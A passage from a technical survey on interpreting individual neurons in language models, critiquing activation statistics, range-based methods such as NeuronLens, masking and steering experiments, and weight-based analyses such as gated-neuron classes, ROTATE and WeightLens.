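The maximum has the opposite problem, tending to rise with text length because longer texts give a neuron more chances to reach a high value. For example, business texts might have 200 tokens and sports texts 20, with a neuron's activation at each token drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. In a pair with one text of each topic, the highest of the 220 activations is equally likely to be at any token. It falls in the business text with probability 200/220, so the AUROC is 0.91. This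 neuron carries no information about the topic, but its AUROC is almost the same as that of the example neuron, which does carry such information. Comparing texts of equal length removes the effect.

Averaging a neuron's activations over each text also changes the shape of the distribution. The mean of many loosely related values tends towards a normal distribution even if the values are mostly zero with a few spikes, so we can learn little about the neuron's behaviour on single tokens from the distribution of its text averages.

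### Assigning ranges to concepts

Most of these statistics measure whether a neuron's activations are higher or lower on a concept than on everything else, so they can miss a concept whose activations fall in the middle of the neuron's range. Suppose a neuron's activation is close to 0 on texts about sport, −3 on half of all other texts and +3 on the rest. The difference of class means is 0, the AUROC is 0.5 and the label explains none of the variance, but the interval from −1 to 1 separates sport from the other texts perfectly.

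This is the best argument for *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, which Haider and colleagues published in its revised form in 2026. Their method, NeuronLens, takes a neuron's activations on texts with a given label and computes their mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. It then assigns the concept the range

$$[\mu-\tau\sigma,\ \mu+\tau\sigma]$$

with $\tau=2.5$. If the activations follow a normal distribution, the range contains 98.8% of them. One neuron can have a range for each of several concepts, and the ranges can overlap.

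Haider and colleagues tested this on five labelled datasets: two of film reviews, AG-News with four news categories, a set of messages sorted into six emotions, and DBPedia-14 with 14 kinds of encyclopedia entry. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on each dataset and used versions of BERT and DistilBERT that others had fine-tuned. They gave Llama-3.2-3B a few examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning it, and kept up to 2,000 texts per class that it had classified correctly.

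Their neurons are hidden-state coordinates near the end of the network, not MLP neurons. They read each coordinate at only one token. In BERT, this is the special token that represents the text, and in GPT-2 and Llama it is the last token, from which the model predicts the label. The activations may therefore reflect the answer the model is about to give as much as the topic of the text, and either would separate the classes.

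### What the normal distributions show

Haider and colleagues report that a coordinate's values on a single concept are approximately normal. Averaged over all coordinates in Llama, skewness was within 0.01 of zero on every dataset, and kurtosis ranged from 3.2 to 4.0. They also measured the largest gap between each coordinate's cumulative distribution function and that of a normal distribution (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic). Between 91% and nearly 100% of coordinates had a gap of at most 0.1, which they counted as practically normal.

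An average skewness of zero is weak evidence of symmetry, because coordinates skewed to the left cancel those skewed to the right. The 0.1 threshold is also lenient. An equal mixture of the business and sports activations from the earlier example has a gap of only 0.02 from a normal distribution. Even if the two means were 1 and 3, four standard deviations apart, the gap would be 0.099. That distribution would still count as practically normal, though it has two humps with a valley about a quarter as high as the peaks. The test can therefore miss activations clustered in disconnected islands, which Haider and colleagues suggest it would reveal. Kurtosis is more informative here. It would be 1.7 for the two-humped distribution, and the reported averages are all above 3, so most coordinates probably don't have this shape.

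A simpler reason to expect normal distributions is that each hidden-state coordinate is a sum of contributions from every earlier layer, and each MLP contribution is itself a sum over thousands of neurons. Sums of many terms often look normal unless a few terms dominate or the terms are strongly related. The results from different layers of GPT-2 fit this explanation. On AG-News, 79% of coordinates passed the test in layer 1 and at least 95% in every later layer, but separate distributions for the four classes began to appear only around layers 5 and 6. Because the coordinates were close to normal before they distinguished the concepts, their normal shape isn't evidence that they encode those concepts. Repeating the test on randomly rotated coordinates would show whether the original axes matter.

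Haider and colleagues compare their distributions with those of Gurnee and colleagues, but Gurnee and colleagues measured MLP pre-activations over unlabelled text. They also found normal distributions mostly in neurons that didn't recur across models. The recurring neurons, which were usually interpretable, had non-normal distributions.

A mean and a standard deviation would often describe MLP activations badly. If an MLP neuron is off on 30% of sports texts and has an activation of 3 on the rest, the mean is 2.1, the standard deviation is about 1.4, and the range runs from −1.3 to 5.5. Because this range includes zero, every text on which the neuron is off would fall in the range for sport.

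### How much the ranges overlap

NeuronLens depends on the claim that different concepts occupy different parts of a neuron's scale with limited overlap. The business and sports neuron shows how much separation this requires. Its AUROC of 0.92 would impress most researchers. The sports range, with $\tau=2.5$, runs from −0.25 to 2.25 and contains 69% of the business activations as well. A narrower range excludes more of them but also misses more sport:

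| $\tau$ | Sports range | Sports texts inside | Business texts inside | Sport's share of texts inside, if half of all texts are sport | The same, if 1% are sport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 to 1.25 | 38% | 6% | 86% | 6% |
| 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 68% | 16% | 81% | 4% |
| 2.5 | −0.25 to 2.25 | 99% | 69% | 59% | 1.4% |

If sport makes up 1% of the texts, only about 1.4% of the activations in the "sports range" come from sport, so an activation in that range barely raises the probability that the text is about sport. To keep 95% of business texts out of the widest range, the means would have to be 4.1 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.998.

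Haider and colleagues measured overlap using AUROC for every pair of classes, and sorted the results into four bands. Combining the top two bands gives the share of pairs with more than 50% overlap:

| Model | Dataset | Overlap below 25% | Overlap above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | DBPedia-14 | 86% | 8% |
| BERT | AG-News | 52% | 28% |
| BERT | Emotions | 56% | 26% |
| GPT-2 | DBPedia-14 | 67% | 20% |
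| GPT-2 | AG-News | 23% | 50% |
| GPT-2 | Emotions | 22% | 52% |
| Llama | DBPedia-14 | 27% | 48% |
| Llama | AG-News | 18% | 56% |
| Llama | Emotions | 4% | 76% |

"Limited overlap" is a fair description of BERT, particularly on DBPedia-14, but not of Llama, where around half of the pairs or more overlap by over 50% on every dataset. BERT and GPT-2 had been trained on these labels, and such training favours separating the classes just before the output. Llama had not been trained on them, and it is the closest of the three to a model that people would want to interpret.

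Even the lowest band may contain ranges that overlap heavily. One natural way to convert AUROC into an overlap is $2(1-\text{AUROC})$, which gives 16% for the business and sports neuron, yet most business texts still fall within the sports range.

When Haider and colleagues combined all the datasets for Llama, 43% of class pairs overlapped by less than 25%, a higher share than in any single dataset. Classes from different datasets can differ in source, style and prompt as well as in concept. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that texts from different sources occupied separate regions of BERT's vector space, so the extra separation may not come from the concepts.

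The overlap between sets of salient neurons, which motivated the method, is also hard to interpret. For positive and negative film reviews, the sets shared about twice as many neurons as random sets would. Haider and colleagues chose the sets by average absolute activation, which ranks a coordinate with a large constant offset highly for every class, even if it doesn't respond to any of them. The overlap between random sets is therefore too low a baseline. A better one would be the overlap between the salient sets for two random halves of the same dataset, or for the two classes after shuffling the labels.

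Haider and colleagues also used Gemini Pro, a Google model, to compare texts from the bottom, middle and top of the range for one news category, on two coordinates. The prompt included the class labels and each text's position in the range. Gemini described the middle examples as typical of the category and those at the edges as leaning towards other categories. The evidence for this can be weak. For example, a report on genetically altered mice that could run for hours counted as leaning towards sport because of the phrase "marathon racers". Because the prompt gave the positions, Gemini could have fitted its descriptions to the expected pattern. Repeating the test with shuffled positions would show how often it reports the pattern even when the positions are wrong.

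### Masking a range

Haider and colleagues tested whether the ranges affect the model's output by setting activations to zero. Whole-neuron masking zeroes every selected coordinate on every text, while range masking zeroes a coordinate only when its value falls in the range for the target concept. An ideal mask would make the model fail on the target class without changing its performance on the other classes.

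They selected 30% of the coordinates in Llama and 50% in GPT-2. The figures are falls in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model and dataset | Target class, whole neurons | Target class, ranges | Other classes, whole neurons | Other classes, ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AG-News | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, Emotions | 79.5 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama, DBPedia-14 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |
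| GPT-2, AG-News | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, Emotions | 73.5 | 73.7 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia-14 | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |

Both masks damage the target class about equally, but range masking does less damage to the other classes, except in BERT, where neither mask reduced their accuracy. Masking whole neurons for AG-News raised Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 7.0 to 12.8, while masking ranges raised it to 8.0. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, masking whole neurons lowered accuracy from 53% to 51%, and masking ranges left it at 53%.

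Range masking does have a benefit, but in Llama it is still far from selective. On AG-News, the model lost nearly half of its accuracy on the classes that the mask was not meant to affect.

Range masking is also milder than whole-neuron masking by construction, because it zeroes only values that whole-neuron masking would also zero. If 1,000 coordinates all behave like the business and sports neuron, masking their sports ranges zeroes about 990 of them on a sports text and about 690 on a business text. More values remain on the business text, so the model probably classifies it better, even though no single coordinate reliably indicates sport. Small differences across many coordinates could produce the whole effect.

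Haider and colleagues don't report a control that zeroes the same number of activations. One could zero a random 69% of the selected values on business texts and compare the damage. If the model did as well as it does with the range-based method, the number of surviving values would explain the result, regardless of their position on the scale. Ranges of the same width in the wrong place, or along randomly rotated axes, would also be useful controls.

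The perplexity result has a similar weakness. The ranges come from one token in a classification prompt, and activations on ordinary Wikipedia text may often lie outside them because the context is different. The mask would then have little effect on that text, whether or not it targets a concept.

Changing $\tau$ shows how the two masks are connected. In GPT-2 on AG-News, accuracy on the target class fell from 90% at $\tau=0.3$ to 61% at $\tau=2.4$, then levelled off near 60%. Accuracy on the other classes fell only from 94.5% to 93.1% at first, but dropped to 88.0% at $\tau=4.5$. As the range widens, fewer target-class activations remain to be removed, and the range covers more activations from the other classes.

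The advantage of range masking also depends on the layer. Haider and colleagues chose to intervene at the end of GPT-2 because the side effects were smallest there. Two layers earlier, in layer 10, range masking reduced accuracy on the other classes by 23 points, compared with 14 for whole-neuron masking. It also reduced accuracy on the target class more (53 points against 43). These figures are averages over the six target classes of the Emotions dataset, with 20% of coordinates selected. Even at the end of the network, range masking for one AG-News class cut GPT-2's average confidence in the correct answer on the other classes by 51 points, while whole-neuron masking cut it by 4. Zeroing only some values can apparently produce combinations that the model handles worse than if all of them were zero.

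More specific concepts gave clearer results in Llama. Accuracy on question marks fell by 94 points with whole neurons and 89 with ranges, while accuracy on full stops and exclamation marks fell by 23 and 9 points. Accuracy on the pronouns "they" and "them" fell by about 40 points with either method, but the loss on other pronouns was 34 points with whole neurons and 4 with ranges. The test texts here were separate from those used to compute the ranges. The concepts are tokens the model is about to predict, so the results show more about what the coordinates promote than what they respond to.

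Softer interventions showed the same general pattern. Scaling the selected activations down instead of zeroing them raised Llama's perplexity by 2.9 to 3.7 on DBPedia-14 when applied to whole neurons, and by 0.5 to 0.8 when applied to ranges. Haider and colleagues preferred a version that adapts to the distance from the concept's mean:

$$x\ \to\ 0.5\cdot\frac{|x-\mu|}{2.5\,\sigma}\cdot x$$

A value at the mean becomes zero, a value at the edge of the range is halved, and a value just beyond the edge is unchanged. Accuracy on the other classes fell by 11 to 31 points, less than with the fixed scaling, and perplexity rose by at most 0.6. They also masked ranges of sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B. With the smaller of two dictionaries, accuracy on the other classes fell by 14 points and perplexity rose by 1.0, compared with 17 points and 9.5 when they masked whole features.

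A comparison that uses no ranges is more demanding. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, here one based on the difference between the average activations on the target class and on the rest. Haider and colleagues applied it to Llama on AG-News and compared it with range masking that used $\tau=1$ and covered every coordinate:

| Target class | Fall in target accuracy, steering | Fall in target accuracy, ranges | Fall in other classes, steering | Fall in other classes, ranges |
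|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 95 | 16 | 19 |
| 1 | 98 | 98 | 1 | 34 |
| 2 | 100 | 91 | 35 | 29 |
| 3 | 98 | 89 | 3 | 39 |

Steering failed completely on one class and raised perplexity more than range masking did. But for two of the other three classes, it removed the target almost entirely while hardly affecting the rest, which range masking didn't achieve for any class. A single direction across all coordinates can therefore isolate some of these concepts better than a separate range for each coordinate.

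### Ranges found by clustering

Vision researchers have also used activation ranges, which they found by clustering. La Rosa and colleagues (2023) grouped each neuron's activations into clusters of similar values and looked for a description of each cluster. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) applies the same procedure to 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an image classifier, where a neuron has an activation at each location in the image. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, splits each neuron's activations into five ranges. For each range, a search then finds the logical formula of up to three concepts, such as "(cat AND white) OR dog", whose regions best match the locations with activations in that range.

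The match is the intersection over union (IoU), the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together. With concept regions drawn by human annotators, the average IoU fell steadily from 0.219 for the lowest range to 0.070 for the highest. Large regions overlap more by chance, and the lowest range probably covers the most area, so these averages don't establish that a neuron's weak activations are more meaningful than its strong ones. For example, if a range covered 37% of the image area and its formula covered 35%, they would score about 0.22 even if they were unrelated. Comparing the ranges fairly would require a chance level for each.

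NeuronLens finds where each label's activations lie, so its ranges can overlap and leave gaps. K-means clustering uses no labels and divides the activation scale into five non-overlapping intervals, even if the activations form a single smooth hump.

The difference matters for rare concepts. With equal numbers of business and sports texts, K-means with two clusters would split the activations at 1.5 and put 84% of each class in its own cluster. If sports texts made up only 1% of the total, K-means would split the business activations roughly in half, and only about 2% of the lower cluster would be sports texts. Neither method can recover a rare concept from a single neuron when a common concept produces similar activations.

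Both methods improve on reading only the top examples because they cover the whole activation scale. Oikarinen and Weng (2024) support this aim in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, reporting that the highest activation range accounts for a very small share of a neuron's causal effect, and that the inputs behind lower activations are often very different from the highest-activating ones and hard to predict from them. However, they describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts instead of a set of ranges.

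The two descriptions make different predictions when concepts occur together. Suppose sport adds 1 to a neuron's activation and business adds 2. Under the weighted sum, an article about the sale of a football club would have an activation of about 3. With the standard deviation of 0.5 from before, this is above the sports range but within the business range, which ends at 3.25, so NeuronLens would attribute it to business alone. AG-News can't distinguish the two descriptions because each of its articles has exactly one label, but a dataset in which some texts have both labels could.

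## Reading a neuron from its weights and the sign of its activation

A neuron's weights are the same for every text, whereas its top examples, statistics and ranges depend on which texts a researcher runs through the model. The input weights show what the neuron detects, and the output vector shows what it adds. Weights are also faster to analyze. Gerstner and Schütze needed less than a minute per model to compare the weight vectors of every neuron, but about 25 hours to collect the strongest activations of one model.

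### From an output vector to a list of tokens

At the end of the network, the model normalises the residual vector and takes its dot product with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. These vectors form the unembedding matrix, and the dot products are the tokens' scores, or logits. A neuron adds a multiple of $w_{\text{out},j}$ to the residual stream, so a researcher can apply the same step to $w_{\text{out},j}$ alone. One multiplies each coordinate by the learned scale $\gamma$ of the final normalisation, takes the dot product with each token's vector $U_t$, and sorts the tokens by the result:

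$$z_t=(\gamma\odot w_{\text{out},j})\cdot U_t$$

For models with LayerNorm, one also has to subtract the mean of the vector's coordinates first. The neuron's direct effect on a token's logit is then $m_j z_t$, divided by the factor the final normalisation applies to the whole residual vector.

Take the worked neuron from earlier, with output vector $(0.5,-1)$ and activation −2.19, set $\gamma$ to 1, and suppose the vocabulary has three tokens:

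| Token | Its unembedding vector | $z_t$ | $m_j z_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | (1, −1) | 1.5 | −3.29 |
| "cat" | (2, 0) | 1 | −2.19 |
| "the" | (0, 1) | −1 | 2.19 |

"Dog" is first on the list, but at this position the neuron lowers "dog" and raises "the". In a ReLU model, a neuron always promotes the tokens at the top of the list, but in a gated model it can promote those at either end, and the weights alone don't determine which.

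Gurnee and colleagues sorted GPT-2's neurons by the kurtosis and skewness of their token scores, calculated over the vocabulary instead of over activations. High kurtosis means that a few tokens stand out. The neuron is a prediction neuron if those tokens have high scores (positive skewness) and a suppression neuron if they have low scores (negative skewness). Gerstner and Schütze looked for these roles and a few related ones in OLMo-7B, using their own thresholds, and found that fewer than 1% of its 352,256 neurons qualified for any of them.

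Most neurons may have little direct effect on the next-token logits. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, trained GELU models with up to 405 million parameters and classified every neuron in the largest by the effect of its contribution. About one neuron in twelve moved the next-token logits by more than their cut-off, a quarter of the gap between the two highest logits. Five in six of these were in the last quarter of the layers. About seven in ten of all the neurons moved the logits by less than that and affected neurons in later layers. A different cut-off would change the proportions, but a token list for a neuron in the middle of a network needs some independent support.

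Researchers can also project neurons' output vectors onto the components that read them. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ranks GPT-2's neurons by how strongly their weights couple to five induction heads. Fixing the top 1,000 neurons at their average activations removed 19.5% of the benefit the model gets from copying repeated text, compared with 0.1% for random sets of the same size. Fixing only the top 100 removed less than 1%, so the ranking identified a group of neurons that matters but no single neuron that does.

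### Six classes of gated neuron

Vocabulary projection examines one weight vector at a time. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) instead compared a neuron's weight vectors with one another. If the output vector points the same way as the linear input weights, a neuron with an open gate adds more of the direction it reads, which they call enrichment. If it points the opposite way, the neuron removes some of that direction, which they call depletion. They separate further cases by the absolute value of the cosine between the gate weights and the output vector, since the cosine's sign is arbitrary.

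A cosine counts as different from zero if its size exceeds 0.5. The shares in the last column follow from their counts for OLMo-7B:

| Class | cos(in, out) | Size of cos(gate, out) | Effect when the gate is open | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Adds more of the direction that both input vectors read | 0.1% |
| Conditional enrichment | Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 | The same for the linear input's direction, if a separate gate direction is present | 34.7% |
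| Depletion | Below −0.5 | Above 0.5 | Removes the direction it reads | 0.2% |
| Conditional depletion | Below −0.5 | Below 0.5 | The same, if a separate gate direction is present | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | Near 0 | Above 0.5 | Adds or removes the gate's direction, in proportion to the linear input | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | Near 0 | Below 0.5 | Writes a direction that it doesn't read | 54.6% |

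Gerstner and Schütze ran the comparison on 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of neurons fell outside the orthogonal class, rising to 50% in layers 7 to 11, and more than 80% of those were conditional enrichment neurons. In all 12 models, the median cosine between linear input and output weights was positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones. They suggest that enrichment neurons add related information as a first step in recalling facts, such as "Dublin" when the residual stream contains "Ireland", and that depletion neurons later remove what isn't needed for the prediction. They left the ablation experiments that would test this to future work.

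This pattern is specific to gated models. In the largest ungated model that Oh and colleagues trained, 83% of output vectors pointed against the direction their neuron responds to. In a set of smaller ungated models, almost no early neurons amplified what they read, while between a quarter and a half of neurons in the back half of the network did. This nearly reverses the order in gated models, so conclusions about what early neurons do in GPT-2 shouldn't be applied to Llama.

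### What depends on the 0.5 threshold

OLMo-7B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. Two random vectors in that space typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, so a cosine of 0.5 is far larger than chance would produce. It is still a lenient threshold compared with the ideal classes, whose cosines are 1 or −1. When two vectors have a cosine of 0.5, only a quarter of one vector's squared length lies along the other, so an "enrichment" neuron can write mostly in directions that it doesn't read.

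Some labels would change if the threshold of 0.5 moved slightly. Neuron 29.10900 (layer 29, neuron 10900) has a gate–output cosine of −0.4992, which makes it a conditional depletion neuron, but at a threshold of 0.49 it would be a plain depletion neuron. Neuron 28.4737, the example of enrichment, narrowly passes with 0.5048.

The largest class, the "orthogonal" neurons, is the most sensitive to the choice of threshold. Gerstner and Schütze plotted every neuron by its cosines and found no cluster at zero. Many "orthogonal" neurons belong to clusters above or below zero, so they too partly write what they read. In *Closed Gates Leak*, Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) drop the threshold and use only the sign of the agreement between the two vectors, after adjusting for the normalisation's scale. By that rule, between 53% and 91% of the neurons in the middle layers of ten gated models strengthen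 what they read. The claim that half of OLMo-7B's neurons write something unrelated to their input depends on the threshold, but the change of sign from early to late layers does not.

A small cosine also doesn't show that two vectors represent different concepts. Most neurons in the 12 models have nearly perpendicular gate and linear input weights, yet in several case studies both seemed to detect the same concept. For example, the vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are perpendicular, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with $(1,1)$. If a concept lies along $(1,1)$, a neuron with these input weights produces a strong positive activation only where both coordinates are positive. That is half the area where either vector alone has a positive dot product with the input. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking.

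### Four combinations of signs

The classes describe a neuron's effect when its gate is open. Swish is slightly negative for negative gate values, so a closed gate reverses that effect. For example, an enrichment neuron with a linear input of 2 and a gate value of 1 has an activation of 1.46, so it adds to the direction it reads. If the gate value is −1 instead, the activation is −0.54 and the neuron subtracts from that direction.

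Gerstner and Schütze designed GLUScope to show these cases separately, with one category for each combination of gate sign and linear input sign. Their main example is neuron 31.9634, in the last layer of OLMo-7B. Its output vector projects to "again" and a few similar tokens, and both of its input vectors project to the opposite of "again".

| Gate value | Linear input | Share of tokens | Activation | Effect on "again" | Strongest texts |
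|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Negative | 67.7% | Down to −5.12 | Lowers it | Next token is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
| Negative | Negative | 17.3% | Up to 1.58 | Raises it | "Again" is often the next token, or a plausible one, as after "once" |
| Positive | Positive | 15% with the row below | Up to 3.48 | Raises it | No obvious pattern |
| Negative | Positive | See above | Weakly negative | Lowers it | No obvious pattern |

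A search for the highest activations would return the third row, and a search for the lowest would return the first. Neither would find the texts about "again", whose activations are at most 1.58. Swish never goes below −0.28, so an activation of 1.58 with the gate closed requires a linear input of about −5.7. The linear input for these texts is far from zero, but the closed gate lets only a fraction of it through.

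The frequency of each case predicted from the weights was also wrong. The two input vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.72, so if the inputs to the MLP pointed equally in all directions, the gate and the linear input would have the same sign on about 75% of tokens. They have the same sign on at most 32%. Real inputs occupy a small, lopsided part of the space, and the neuron's own weights don't show which part.

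In a gated model, the skewness of a token list can't distinguish prediction from suppression. Gerstner and Schütze therefore multiplied it by the cosine between the two input vectors, as a guess at the activation's usual sign. They warned that the guess isn't very trustworthy. Their method classifies 31.9634 as a prediction neuron for "again", although the neuron suppresses "again" on more than two thirds of tokens.

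Their two papers also list the neuron with opposite signs. The 2025 study gives its extremes as 5.12 and −3.48, with an output vector that points away from "again". Both descriptions are correct, because the signs of the linear input and output weights can be flipped together without changing the neuron's effect.

Weakly negative gates are common. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that 62% to 83% of gates are closed at a given token in their ten models. A neuron that strengthens the direction it reads when its gate is open subtracts a little of that direction when the gate is closed. Summed over all its neurons, a gated MLP subtracts on average 15% to 46% of a direction in its input, and closed neurons of this kind account for at least 59% of the effect in every model. The MLP still amplifies between a fifth and a third of directions. Dam and Gopalakrishnan also continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B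 while gradually removing the negative part of Swish. Neighbouring layers, which had partly cancelled each other's contributions, stopped doing so, and prediction loss rose by 0.165 nats. The same training with the ordinary Swish left the cancellation almost unchanged.

In OLMo-7B, the higher the cosine between a neuron's linear input and output weights, the less often its gate is open. The neurons that look most like enrichers therefore subtract weakly most often. They still enrich on tokens where their activations are large, so "enrichment" describes them on only some tokens.

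### One neuron for singular and plural

Negative activations can be strong and easy to read too. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, studied how Gemma 2B, a gated model, chooses between verbs such as "has" and "have". The MLP in layer 13 contributes the most to the choice, and most of its contribution comes from neuron 2069. The neuron's activation is positive after a plural subject, which promotes "are" and "were", and negative after a singular subject, which promotes "is", "has" and "was". The same holds for the Spanish verbs in their data.

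The neuron's input can also be traced to one attention head in the same layer, which writes a signal for the subject's number. The dot product of the head's output with the neuron's linear input weights is positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones. The input weights, output weights and activations all support the same interpretation, which is about the strongest evidence available for a single neuron without intervening on it. A list of the neuron's highest activations would show only plural subjects and miss the negative activations for singular ones.

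### ROTATE: several token lists from one neuron

Few neurons have an output vector with one clear theme. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) try to split the other output vectors into several vectors, each with a single theme. They start from the observation that neurons with one clear theme have high kurtosis over the vocabulary. Earlier work had identified output vectors in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that each promote a single concept. The median vector in this set had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama and 95% in OLMo.

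Their method, ROTATE, takes one weight vector $w$ and looks for a nearby vector $v$ of the same length whose token list has higher kurtosis. It minimises

$$-\lambda\log\big(1+\mathrm{Kurt}(z)\big)+1-\cos(w,v)$$

where $z$ is the projection of $v$ onto the vocabulary and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims. The vector $v$ is a mirror image of $w$:

$$v=\Big(I-2\frac{hh^\top}{\lVert h\rVert^2}\Big)w$$

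and the algorithm adjusts $h$. Such a reflection can turn $w$ into any vector of equal length, so the cosine term is all that ties the result to the neuron. Once the search settles, ROTATE masks the tokens that stand out in $z$ and starts again, which forces it to find a different theme. Fifty rounds give fifty vectors, called vocabulary channels. Together they reconstruct the original direction with a cosine above 0.95.

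Finding the channels takes no text. Describing them does, because a language model writes each description from the channel's top 50 tokens and its top activating texts. For the first test, another prompt produced 40 texts that fit a description and 40 that didn't, and a channel passed if the neuron fired significantly more on the first set. In the second, a language model saw a text that activates the neuron and chose the best of five descriptions, four of them from other neurons. Avrahamy and colleagues used 100 random neurons per layer:

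| | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 4 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test: ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| First test: best SAE method | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| First test: random | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Second test: ROTATE | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Second test: best SAE method | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Second test: random | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

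ROTATE beats sparse autoencoder features chosen for their match to the neuron's weights in every column. But those autoencoders were trained to reconstruct residual-stream activations rather than weights, so they were not built for this task. In the first test, 17% to 25% of random descriptions pass, whereas a test at the 5% level should pass only about 5% of unrelated descriptions. Perhaps texts written to fit any specific description activate neurons more than neutral texts do, in which case part of ROTATE's score would also come from this effect. In Gemma, just over half of the channels still fail.

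As a control, Avrahamy and colleagues also split neurons in Gemma by repeatedly taking the top tokens of the plain projection and masking them. This did no better than chance, which suggests that reading further down a neuron's token list can't replace finding separate directions.

They then removed channels from the weights. On texts that best matched the removed channel, the neuron's activation dropped towards zero, while on other texts it hardly changed. Much of this follows from the arithmetic, because removing $v$ (scaled to length 1) from $w$ lowers the dot product with an input $x$ by $(w\cdot v)(v\cdot x)$, and the matching texts were the ones with a large $v\cdot x$. In a less circular test, on the output side, they inserted an output vector into a prompt that makes the model put the vector into words, and counted the channel's top tokens in the model's answers. Removing the channel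 cut this count by 87% to 90%. Removing a different channel from the same neuron increased it by 14% to 24% on average, though with a very wide spread.

When the channels were combined into a single description per neuron, the descriptions did best on texts that activated the neuron less strongly than its top examples. On texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, a language model chose these descriptions over those from a strong activation-based method in 63% to 69% of comparisons. On the top 100, they nearly tied with a method that uses both top texts and vocabulary projection. So weights seem most useful for the activations that lists of top examples leave out.

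Avrahamy and colleagues say they split the gate weights for these input-side tests because the gate's activation is mostly positive. Dam and Gopalakrishnan study the same Llama model, among others, and most gates in its middle layers are closed. The gate's activation can therefore be mostly positive when the neuron activates strongly, but not when every token is counted. The tests leave closed-gate behaviour largely unexamined.

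### WeightLens: the same idea for learned features

The learned features of a transcoder, a network trained to imitate an MLP layer using a few active features from a large dictionary, also have weights. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it activates, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) describe features from these vectors using WeightLens, a method that needs neither a text corpus nor a language model to write the descriptions.

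WeightLens first projects the encoder vector onto the model's input embeddings (the vectors that represent each token when it enters the network) and the decoder vector onto the unembedding matrix. It keeps only tokens whose scores are at least 4 standard deviations from the mean in GPT-2, or 4.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The thresholds are strict because vocabularies are large. If GPT-2's 50,257 scores followed a normal distribution, one or two would be more than 4 standard deviations above the mean by chance.

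Next it finds features in earlier layers whose decoder vectors align unusually well with the feature's encoder vector, and adds their tokens to the candidates. Finally it runs the candidates through the model and discards any that don't activate the feature. It has no comparable check for the output tokens, so Golimblevskaia and colleagues treat them as an optional part of a description.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues report that the descriptions match or exceed those of existing methods for features that don't depend on context. The method is limited to these features because it keeps a token only if the token activates the feature by itself. Even for units trained to be sparse, the method accepts a strong weight only after a forward pass confirms it.

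### What the weights leave out

Projecting an early neuron's weights onto the unembedding matrix often gives a meaningless list of tokens, because the residual stream in early layers still largely represents the current token, and later layers transform what the neuron writes before it reaches the logits. Projecting onto the input embeddings instead can help. In a quick look at OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze found that neuron 4.10882 activates on "Italy", and that projecting its weight vectors onto the input embeddings gives tokens including "Italy" and "Rome". They chose neurons that looked interesting, so the example doesn't show how often this works.

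Avrahamy and colleagues could use layer 4 of Gemma-2-2B only because the model's input embeddings and unembedding matrix are the same. They suggest that early neurons are harder to split because their representations are more spread out. Their Gemma scores don't show this clearly (0.46 in layer 4 and 0.47 in layer 18), and their table has no early layer for Llama.

The second gap is that the weights show how a neuron responds to any input but not how often that input occurs, as the forecast for 31.9634 showed. Transcoders have the same problem on a larger scale. Two features can have strongly aligned weights but never be active together. When Ameisen and colleagues, whose work Golimblevskaia and colleagues build on, averaged the connections between features over a dataset, the results often differed substantially from the raw weights.

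### When the input and output readings disagree

A neuron's input and output sides often differ without conflicting. Neuron 29.10900 promotes "these". Its input weights respond to "today" and "nowadays", and to the absence of "these". The text that activates it most strongly says that social media tools "change and come and go at the drop of a hat", where "these days" would be a natural continuation. The input side is evidence about when the neuron acts and the output side is evidence about what it then does, so a label taken from one is wrong about the other.

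In a depletion neuron, the two sides correspond to the same tokens with opposite signs, so a label from one side can mislead. The output vector gives the neuron's exact direct effect per unit of activation, but not the sign of the activation. Finding the sign requires activations from real text, with the gate and the linear input recorded separately. If the texts and the token list share no theme, as often happens in the middle layers, the texts are still evidence of what the neuron responds to on that corpus, but the token list is weak evidence of anything, because later neurons and heads may be the ones that use the output.

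Neuron 31.9634 is in the last layer, so only the final normalisation comes between its output and the logits. Switching it off would raise the logit for "again" on more than two thirds of tokens, although its token list suggests that this would lower it.

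## Testing written descriptions of neurons

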